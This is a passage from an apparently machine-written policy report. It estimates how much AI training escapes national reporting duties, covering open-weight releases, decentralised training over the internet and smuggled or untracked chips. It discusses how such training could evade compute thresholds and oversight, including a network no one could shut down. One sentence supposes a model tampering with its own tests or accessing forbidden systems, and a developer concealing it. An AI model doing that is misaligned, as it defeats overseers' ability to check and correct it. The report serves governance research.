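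Timing is the weakest part of the argument. An EU notification may be due before training starts, whereas publication comes after training ends. Moonshot AI opened its K3 service on 16 July 2026 and promised in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), to release the weights by 27 July. Governments that relied on public information had 11 days to test the model before anyone could download it. After that, Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model if it found a problem, whereas a company that keeps its weights private could.

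Published weights show how many parameters a model has but not how many tokens it was trained on, so outsiders need the developer's token count to calculate training compute. They can check the result against an estimate based on the model's benchmark scores, but Epoch AI found that such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. The method could expose a wildly false claim, but not a report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25.

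Training data are harder still to reconstruct. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none fully disclosed how its data were put together. A Swiss public consortium released its data and training code along with its weights, so fuller disclosure is possible, but the leading developers don't do this. Without the data, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company removed dangerous material from the training set or distilled a competitor's model.

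Publishing one model does not reveal the others a company has trained. Alibaba published Qwen3-235B, which took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but offered its larger Qwen3-Max only as an online service. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the closed model probably exceeded the EU threshold. The public knew that Qwen3-Max existed, but companies may also train models without announcing them. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) searched leaderboards, model libraries and news in 16 languages for large models, but could not determine how many unannounced ones there were. An open-weight developer might also keep a stronger version of a published model private for months or permanently.

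Developers can also keep accidents during training private. The Kimi K2 report describes a new technique for keeping training stable, a problem Moonshot could be proud of having solved. If a model had tampered with its own tests or accessed systems it should not have, the company could have left that out of the report, and outsiders would be unlikely to find any trace of it in the weights. California's duty to report incidents does not apply to models as small as K2.

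After release, the original developer can't track how the model is used either. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), researchers who study how people use open models rely heavily on Hugging Face, which counts downloads and records which models people have used as a base for others. Those records cover only the derivatives that people upload. A laboratory that downloads a model, trains it further on its own machines and keeps the result leaves no public record beyond one added download.

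Anyone estimating what these developers could build can treat a published model as known from the day of its release and allow separately for what its developer has not released. Private modifications of published models are too numerous and too well hidden to count individually, so it is safer to assume that any organisation with a few hundred modern chips and skilled staff could have the best published model, plus perhaps a fifth more training in whatever field it cares about.

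## Training spread over many small sites

The owners of a few hundred chips can do a lot with a published model, even if the chips are in different places. Several groups have trained models on computers in different countries, connected by ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) warns that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on this kind of training staying far behind the frontier, because governments can find a large data centre much more easily than thousands of scattered computers. This kind of training is still far behind, but researchers disagree about how long that will last.

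### One organisation or many contributors

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that policy discussions often confuse the two. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training. It defines decentralised training as having no central coordinator, and gives INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, as an example. Epoch AI and many others call both practices "decentralised", so a claim about decentralised training could refer to either.

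A known company that spreads its training over many sites does not add to the number of developers outside any national reporting duty. The laws count a training run's total operations, so OpenAI would owe the same reports whether it used one building or ten.

Decentralised training could add some developers who fall outside reporting duties, but existing projects are more centrally controlled than the definition suggests. Kryś and colleagues found that no training protocol was fully decentralised in mid-2025. Prime Intellect admitted only approved participants to INTELLECT-1, and a company also designed the run and wrote the software for each of the later projects described below. A government could place a reporting duty on that company. These projects fall below the compute thresholds because their runs are small, and it has not yet mattered that no single owner holds the hardware.

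### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The usual way to split a training run across many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. It then calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter. The groups average their gradients and all make the same change before starting the next batch. Because a gradient has one number per parameter, the groups must exchange gradients about as large as the model at every step.

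Epoch AI works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, on home connections that upload 60 million bits per second. Each number takes up 32 bits, and the factor of two covers sending and receiving:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

That is the time for one step. The full run has about 235,000 steps, so it would take around 5,000 years.

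Data centres avoid this problem with special cables and switches. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips within a server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second and separate servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second, while internet links typically carry hundreds of megabits (tens of megabytes) per second. That makes the internet roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers. Messages also take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to arrive over the internet, compared with a few millionths of a second inside a data centre.

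Another weakness of ordinary training is that no step can finish until every chip has done its part. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. A company can swap in a spare chip and restart from a saved copy of the model, but this doesn't work for a network of volunteers whose computers may disconnect every few minutes.

Large companies can pay for faster connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. Each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get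 enough power for one. Volunteers can't lay their own fibre, so they have to send less data.

### Training with less communication

Most decentralised projects use some version of DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the data. It then trains alone for a fixed number of steps, after which the sites compare how far their parameters have moved and average the changes:

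Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

Here M is the number of sites, θ is a parameter's shared value at the start of the round, and θₘ is its value at site m at the end. Suppose a parameter starts at 10, and training moves it to 8 at one site and 7 at another. It has fallen by 2 and 3, so the average change, Δ, is 2.5, and simple averaging gives a new shared value of 7.5. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each update also moves partly in the direction of earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) notes that momentum produces much better models than simple averaging.

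If the sites communicate once every 100 steps, they send a hundredth of the data they would send by communicating after every step. Epoch AI reports that the original method worked with up to 500 steps between exchanges, with only a small loss of quality.

Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind the largest decentralised run so far. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The sites record what they leave out and add it to later rounds, so small changes are sent once they have built up. They exchange updates only every 30 steps, which brings the total reduction to about 4,400-fold.

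In that run, each site computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for about 70 seconds, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1 used a less efficient method and needed more than eight minutes for each exchange, even though its model was a seventh of the size.

Both of these methods require every site to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research, another start-up, instead splits the model so that each participant holds a few layers and passes the results to whoever holds the next ones. Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis compress these results about a hundredfold. No participant ever has all the weights, and Pluralis has designed an extension meant to make it impossible to extract them from the network. A government could not download a model split up in this way to test it.

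### The cost of adding sites

When sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the copies does not fully correct this. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known measurements of this effect. Epoch AI interprets the results to mean that a developer using eight sites instead of one would need 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites, it estimates that the developer would need six times as much.

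The same rule gives the values in between. If eight sites need 1.5 times the compute, each doubling of the number of sites adds about 14%.

| Sites | Compute needed, relative to one site | Compute to match a central run of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10^25 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 6 × 10^25 |

Only the first two rows are based on measurements, and nobody has tested DiLoCo with thousands of sites. The penalty may also be shrinking. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team trained models of up to 9 billion parameters across eight groups of chips and found no meaningful drop in performance compared with ordinary training. For a model with 5 billion parameters, the average score on text tests was 69.8 with their method and 70.1 with ordinary training.

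Google's main interest in the method is reliability. Its researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed roughly every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could adjust to failures spent 58% of its time on useful work, while the new method spent 88%. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a separate test in which Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. Results from eight well-run groups of Google chips are encouraging for other large companies, but they are weaker evidence of what a thousand strangers with different hardware could do.

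The penalty helps regulators because compute thresholds count every operation, including the wasted ones. If the factor of six is right, a network of 10,000 sites that reached the EU's threshold would have a model only as good as one trained in a single data centre with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold would therefore cover less capable models when training is decentralised, provided that somebody in the network had a duty to report.

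### The runs so far

*Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes an early project in which 30 Bengali-speaking volunteers and 10 other collaborators trained a Bengali language model with 17 million parameters. The typical volunteer contributed about a day and a half of chip time. Three years later, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) described a model almost 600 times larger, trained on three continents with computing power from 30 providers.

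The table lists the main runs since then. The compute figures come from the formula introduced earlier, six times the parameters times the tokens.

| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 sites at once, by approval |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | By approval |
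| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 at once on average, open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, open to anyone |

Pluralis had also trained an earlier model with 8 billion parameters. Epoch AI counted that training run among the three largest decentralised ones at the end of 2025, alongside INTELLECT-1 and Consilience.

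Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs, but it is still small. The 2,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples could repeat it in under three days. The run used about a twentieth of the compute set as the EU threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. MIRI's draft treaty has a much lower threshold and would require a member state to report the run.

Covenant AI expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which is serious data centre equipment, so the run was not fully "open to anyone". Seventeen such participants together have the computing power of about 310 H100s, or roughly one part in 50,000 of the world's stock at the start of 2026. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. They earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger with no single owner. Software tested whether each contribution improved the model and rejected those that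 looked copied or faulty.

The Pluralis run comes closer to the popular idea of people lending their home computers. Most of the 330 machines had consumer graphics cards, and over 40 days machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues found that the network processed 63% as much text as data-centre H100s with the same rated computing power would have. That is a respectable result for home internet connections, but the run used only about an eighteenth of the compute of Covenant-72B.

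Models trained this way are well behind the frontier. Lidin and colleagues tested several on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Consilience scored 24%, INTELLECT-1 33% and Covenant-72B 67%. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, scored 66%, although it did better than Covenant-72B on several other tests. The best decentralised model was therefore about level with one released more than two and a half years earlier, which was not at the frontier even then. Published models from companies such as Moonshot are only months behind the frontier.

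### Whether decentralised runs could catch up

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs of all, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. But they were growing much faster, at about 20 times a year since 2020 against 5 times a year at the frontier. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

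1,000 = 4^n, so n ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's figure of five and a half years fits a gap of about 2,000-fold. Estimates of the gap depend on which decentralised run one counts as the largest. Consilience was about 1,700 times smaller than Grok 4, and INTELLECT-1 was about 8,000 times smaller.

The time needed to catch up depends more on the growth rate than on the exact gap. Epoch AI bases its rate on a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. Over five full years, that is 14-fold growth a year, and catching up would take almost seven years. At 10-fold a year, it would take ten. There have been too few large runs to settle the rate, and those in 2026 give some reason to think it has fallen. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and the Pluralis run that followed was much smaller.

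Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised training to catch up this decade, but slow internet connections are not the main reason. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the known ways to save bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger, and that sending updates while the chips keep working would double the size again. Larger models need proportionally more data, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a model 16 times larger would take 256 times as much compute, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A decentralised run above the EU threshold therefore looks technically possible with existing methods, although nobody has tested all of them together at that scale.

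Finding enough chips is the harder problem. Frontier companies can afford their own data centres, which are more efficient, so they have little reason to join a network that trains models over the internet. That leaves small companies, which have much less money. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the most prominent decentralised AI start-ups had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025, or 2% of the cost of the hardware in xAI's first Colossus supercomputer.

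### How large a network could get

Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate an upper limit on this kind of training. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. If it had kept up that rate for 100 days and done nothing but training, it would have reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

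This is probably generous. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is a very different task from training a model, so the raw speeds are not directly comparable. The peak was also brief, coming in the early months of the Covid pandemic. Chips have since improved so much that about 2,500 H100s at 50% utilisation could now match what was then the largest volunteer computing network in history.

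The second precedent is Bitcoin, whose network pays people to run specialised computers. Epoch AI values the network's equipment and buildings at about $30 billion. The computers can't train AI models, but the same money would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would have been a frontier run in 2025. The two precedents suggest that decentralised training runs could grow to between 50 and 5,000 times their size at the end of 2025.

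Epoch AI concludes that the fast growth could last another three to six years. This seems to assume that the ceilings also rise fivefold a year, in line with the frontier. If the ceilings stayed fixed, growth of 20 times a year would reach them in 16 months to three years. Better chips will raise the ceilings, but probably not that fast, so the shorter range is the safer guide.

A decentralised network looks even less likely to catch up with the frontier because the frontier is growing too. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold each year, the largest in five years' time would take about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 500 times the Bitcoin ceiling. The network could only catch up if growth in frontier training slowed sharply.

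Decentralised training is much closer to the legal thresholds than to the frontier. If the largest decentralised run grows 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, it would pass the EU threshold in spring 2027 and California's around the start of 2028. With fivefold annual growth, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029. Even the Folding@home ceiling is above the EU threshold, but passing California's would require a network closer to Bitcoin, with participants paid on a large scale.

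### Disagreement about what this means for thresholds

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in autumn 2024, Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds were already failing before decentralised training became a serious possibility. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small companies. If regulators raise it to spare them, capable models fall below it, because developers also learn to do more with less compute. Ball noted that models with 8 billion parameters had matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. Decentralised training adds to the problem by making the full size of a run harder for a government to see, and almost everyone in AI research has a reason to improve the technique.

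The first part of Ball's argument has held up well. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's score with about half the compute of the EU threshold, and its developer did not need a decentralised network. The second part is still a forecast. Two years later, the largest decentralised run remains far below every compute threshold in the reporting laws, and Ball thought AI training was unlikely to end up resembling Folding@home.

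Alexander Long of Pluralis expects much larger networks. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), he accepts that volunteers alone can't compete with companies but argues that paid contributors could. Bitcoin's network, which pays its miners, drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Long proposes to pay contributors with a share in the finished model. Pluralis therefore wants the weights to be impossible to extract, because a share would be worth little if anyone could copy the model.

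The comparison overstates the potential of decentralised networks because it includes electricity but not the price of the machines. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $24 billion, including the buildings. Seventeen gigawatts would cost around $400 billion, while all of Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion. Contributors would have to invest more than ten times as much as Bitcoin miners have, in return for shares in a model that might not sell. Long's company would profit from such networks, but Long's argument still shows why payment is the right thing to watch. A project that paid contributors reliably could grow much faster than one that depended on goodwill.

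Long also describes the "no-off problem", in which no single party could stop a model that a whole network had trained and was running. Long still thinks such networks would reduce risk overall, because more people could see and influence what they were doing. Even if Long is right, a government might be unable to shut one down when it needed to.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could use control of computing power, think fears about decentralized training are overstated. They told the news site Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier run, even one spread over many locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent a lot of computing power. Secret sites would also need large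 amounts of new fibre between them, and people would notice the construction.

The point about ownership is the strongest part of this case, because low-communication training does not reduce the number of chips a run needs. Kryś and colleagues agree that companies with vast numbers of chips will probably stay ahead, since they can adopt any useful method that smaller groups invent. The point about fibre is weaker now that Google has trained across four regions on links of a few gigabits per second. Both points concern frontier runs. A network trying to reach last year's capabilities would need far fewer chips, and could find them among owners too small for anyone to track.

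MIRI's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that regulations must be able to detect and prevent illicit distributed training, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing.

### Reinforcement learning on published models

Heim and Pilz's case is weaker for reinforcement learning, as Transformer acknowledges. Most of the work there is having the model attempt problems, which many computers can do separately, each using a slightly outdated copy of the model. The computers need to communicate much less often than in ordinary training.

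Prime Intellect tried this with INTELLECT-2, which started from a published model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines helped generate the attempts, according to Epoch AI, and this part of the network used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the decentralised method may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

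A small network could make the most difference by further training an existing model. DeepSeek turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 with roughly 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP of extra training, about one and a half times the total used to train Covenant-72B. A network slightly larger than Covenant's could attempt something similar with the best published model of the day. It would need skilled organisers and machines with enough memory to run a model of that size, but not a thousandfold increase in compute.

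## Counting the chips that no one has declared

Every training run needs chips, however the developer organises it, and outsiders can estimate how many AI chips exist worldwide. Subtracting the chips that reporting developers use gives an upper limit on how many all other developers could have together, without anyone having to identify those developers. This limit is very loose, so estimators also need a way to measure hidden chips directly. The most developed attempt to do so concerns chips smuggled into China.

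### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's earlier figure of more than 15 million is close to its current estimate of 16 million for the end of September 2025. Because buyers need time to install the chips, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

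The number of physical chips was also about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The two figures match by coincidence, because older, slower chips and newer, faster ones averaged about one H100 each.

Epoch AI bases its count on company accounts, analysts' estimates and media reports, and most of its uncertainty ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It counts only dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so the total leaves out smaller manufacturers and consumer graphics cards like the ones in most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, but that matters little because most of the stock is new.

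The stock's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and at that rate it would reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. But the detailed figures on who owns and uses the chips stop at December 2025, so the subtraction uses that date.

### Two ways to subtract

The five largest American owners hold 71% of the total, or about 14.2 million H100-equivalents, of which Google has around 5 million. Everyone else holds the remaining 5.8 million.

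It is also possible to subtract by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers had for research, training and running their models in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
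| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting them from the 12 to 16 million that were running leaves 6 to 10 million. If all five estimates were wrong in the same direction, the remainder could be as small as 3 million or as large as 12 million.

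Subtracting both the owners' and the users' totals from the world's stock would count many chips twice. Together the two totals come to 20.3 million, more than the entire stock. They overlap because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, and the laboratories at Google and Meta use their parent companies' machines.

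Subtracting by user is the better way to measure the blind spot, because of rentals like Tencent's in Japan. It also has a gap, though a smaller one, because if a company does classified work for a government on its own machines, the 6.1 million includes those chips.

### What the remainder contains

Most of the 6 to 10 million H100-equivalents are doing ordinary commercial work. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay for Google's own models. In mid-2025, analysts thought that about half of Meta's capacity went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If the split had not changed, its recommender systems would have had nearly as much computing power as all of Anthropic.

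Epoch AI does not fully break down the rest, but its likely candidates are smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models, and work on images, sound, biology and robotics. Some of these smaller developers must also report, so even the part of the remainder that trains large models is not entirely outside reporting duties.

The public may not know where a chip is even if no one is hiding it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The other 56% must include chips in many ordinary buildings that nobody has yet had a reason to look up.

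The remainder may shrink as a share of the total. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's capacity, and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples, would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Everyone else would still have more chips than before, because the total would be growing so quickly.

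Subtracting the declared chips from the world total is too imprecise to reveal a hidden group, so any estimate of its size has to start from evidence of hiding. An error of 10% in the world total would be 2 million H100-equivalents, three times the median estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

### Estimating smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates how much computing power people moved into China in violation of American export controls. It is useful here mainly because it shows how to measure something that the people involved do not report. Smuggled chips are a different group from the chips held by developers with no national reporting duty. A Chinese company that uses smuggled chips might still file reports with its own government, and a developer with no reporting duty may have bought every chip legally.

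Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain, and someone then has to sell it or pass it on in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the quantity of smuggled chips at both points.

For the export end, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro and press reports of chips missing from data centres belonging to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Much of this is allegation that no court has tested, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI allowed for both problems by discounting the individual cases and then the whole list. It assumed, for instance, that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China. It then scaled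 the total up to account for undiscovered cases, using a median detection rate of 25%. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

For the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Newspaper investigations suggested that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Some buyers presumably arrange their own supply, so Epoch AI assumed that only about 82% of chips pass through these sellers, which raises the total to roughly 145,000. The full model also accounts for a few very large sellers, which raise the total, and separately treats the months in 2025 when the United States had banned the H20 chip. Its median estimate for 2024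 and 2025 combined was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one from the export end because its cases include specific quantities. The resulting median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world total and slightly more than xAI had at the time.

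The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring. Their ranges are so wide that they would have overlapped even if one median had been three times the other. The methods are also not fully independent. Five of the smaller cases appear on both lists, and the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China may be some of the same ones that the Supermicro indictment describes. Blending the estimates produced a narrower range than either method gave alone. That is justified if their errors are unrelated, but both methods depend partly on what journalists found out.

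### How far the detection rate moves the result

Epoch AI calls undetected smuggling the biggest source of uncertainty at the export end. Its estimate that 25% of smuggling is detected draws on research into other offences, which found detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects the rate for chips to be higher than for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments too. The analogy is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI also gives two different ranges for it, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note.

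A median of 530,000 at a detection rate of 25% implies that Epoch AI's discounts cut the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents to about 130,000. Dividing that number by other detection rates gives the middle column below. The last column leaves out the discounts and assumes that every alleged chip reached China.

| Share of smuggling detected | Estimate after discounts | Estimate without discounts |
|---|---|---|
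| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 530,000 | 1.1 million |
| 33% | 400,000 | 850,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 | 350,000 |

The estimate in the bottom row is one-eighth of the estimate in the top row. The second method reduces the effect on the combined estimate because counting sellers in China does not involve this detection rate. If the estimate from Chinese sellers stays at 700,000 and the two estimates have equal weight, the combined estimate ranges from about 430,000 to 1 million, a little more than a twofold difference. Epoch AI gives the export-based estimate more weight, which would make the range somewhat wider.

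A detection rate also applies only to a particular search method. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, searched Chinese procurement documents and Asian trade data for shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips and found about $15 million worth. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy around 850 H100-equivalents, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS states that its count almost certainly understates the true volume, and scaling it up with a detection rate of 25% would still give a figure that is far too low.

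National trade statistics provide a check that does not rely on indictments or news reports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers at Supermicro prices, it would represent roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the true number could be lower. Still, a gap that large in trade with a single country makes the lowest estimates in the table harder to believe.

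### Other estimates of the same trade

Two earlier attempts are close enough to compare. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered 2024 alone. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison puts all three in the same units:

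| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's two-year total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in computing power. The gap is wider in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each worth more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. An estimate of computing power based only on the number of chips can therefore be badly wrong, even if that number is right.

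All three estimates rely at least partly on the CNAS model. ChinaTalk built on it, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of it for the Chinese end. CNAS had one piece of evidence of its own, 132 listings for restricted chips that its researchers found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that the sellers claimed implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since a seller can advertise chips that it doesn't have.

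### A guess about a strict agreement

All these figures apply if governments make only a modest effort to track chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty that would require audits of suppliers, inspections of data centres and monitoring of how owners use their chips. A member of the team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go missing under it.

This is a guess, not based on a model or a list of cases, and its author admits that nobody knows the true number. The top of the range is 50 times the bottom. The missing chips might be ones that owners hid before the agreement began, or gaming cards adapted for AI. The author expects the number to fall over time as hidden chips wear out and inspectors find more of them. These chips would be in countries that had joined the agreement, so hiding them would be cheating, and they do not belong in the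 blind spot proper. But the guess is a reason to doubt any estimate that puts the number of untracked chips near zero. A system that relied on company reports alone would presumably lose track of far more chips, because it would have none of the treaty's inspections.

### From chips to training compute

To convert these numbers into training compute, assume that the chips run for 100 days in 8-bit format at 30% utilisation. That is lower than the 50% in the earlier examples, because a collection of mixed or scattered chips is unlikely to run as well as a purpose-built cluster. The 8-bit format more than makes up for it, so each chip does about a third more than in the earlier 90-day runs in 16-bit format:

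H100-equivalents × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.3 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ H100-equivalents × 5.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The last column compares the results with the training run for Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and was the largest known in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. Companies now disclose so little that larger runs have probably taken place without becoming public.

| Group of chips | H100-equivalents | 100-day run (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
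|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI guess, low | 10,000 | 5 × 10^25 | One-tenth |
| Smuggled, low | 290,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 times |
| MIRI guess, high | 500,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5 times |
| Smuggled, median | 660,000 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 7 times |
| Smuggled, high | 1.6 million | 8 × 10^27 | 16 times |
| Not used by the five leading developers | 6–10 million | 3–5 × 10^28 | 60–100 times |

The bottom row is the upper limit from the subtraction, and it is so high that it rules out almost nothing. Even the smallest figure in the table is more than twice the training compute of GPT-4 and five times the EU threshold.

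### Why nobody could pool them all

Each figure in the table assumes that one developer controls every chip in the group and uses them all to train one model. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A buyer with 250 H100s could reach about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and one with 2,000 could just pass the EU threshold in the same time. Some buyers were probably much larger, because the Supermicro case alone involves up to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If they had all gone to one company, it could have trained a model larger than Grok 4, but the indictment describes a network of brokers and does not show where the servers ended up.

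Putting 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place would take a construction project so large that it would be hard to keep secret. Amazon's New Carlisle site, among the largest in the world, had around 500,000 at the end of 2025 and about 700,000 by mid-2026, by which time it had cost $35 billion.

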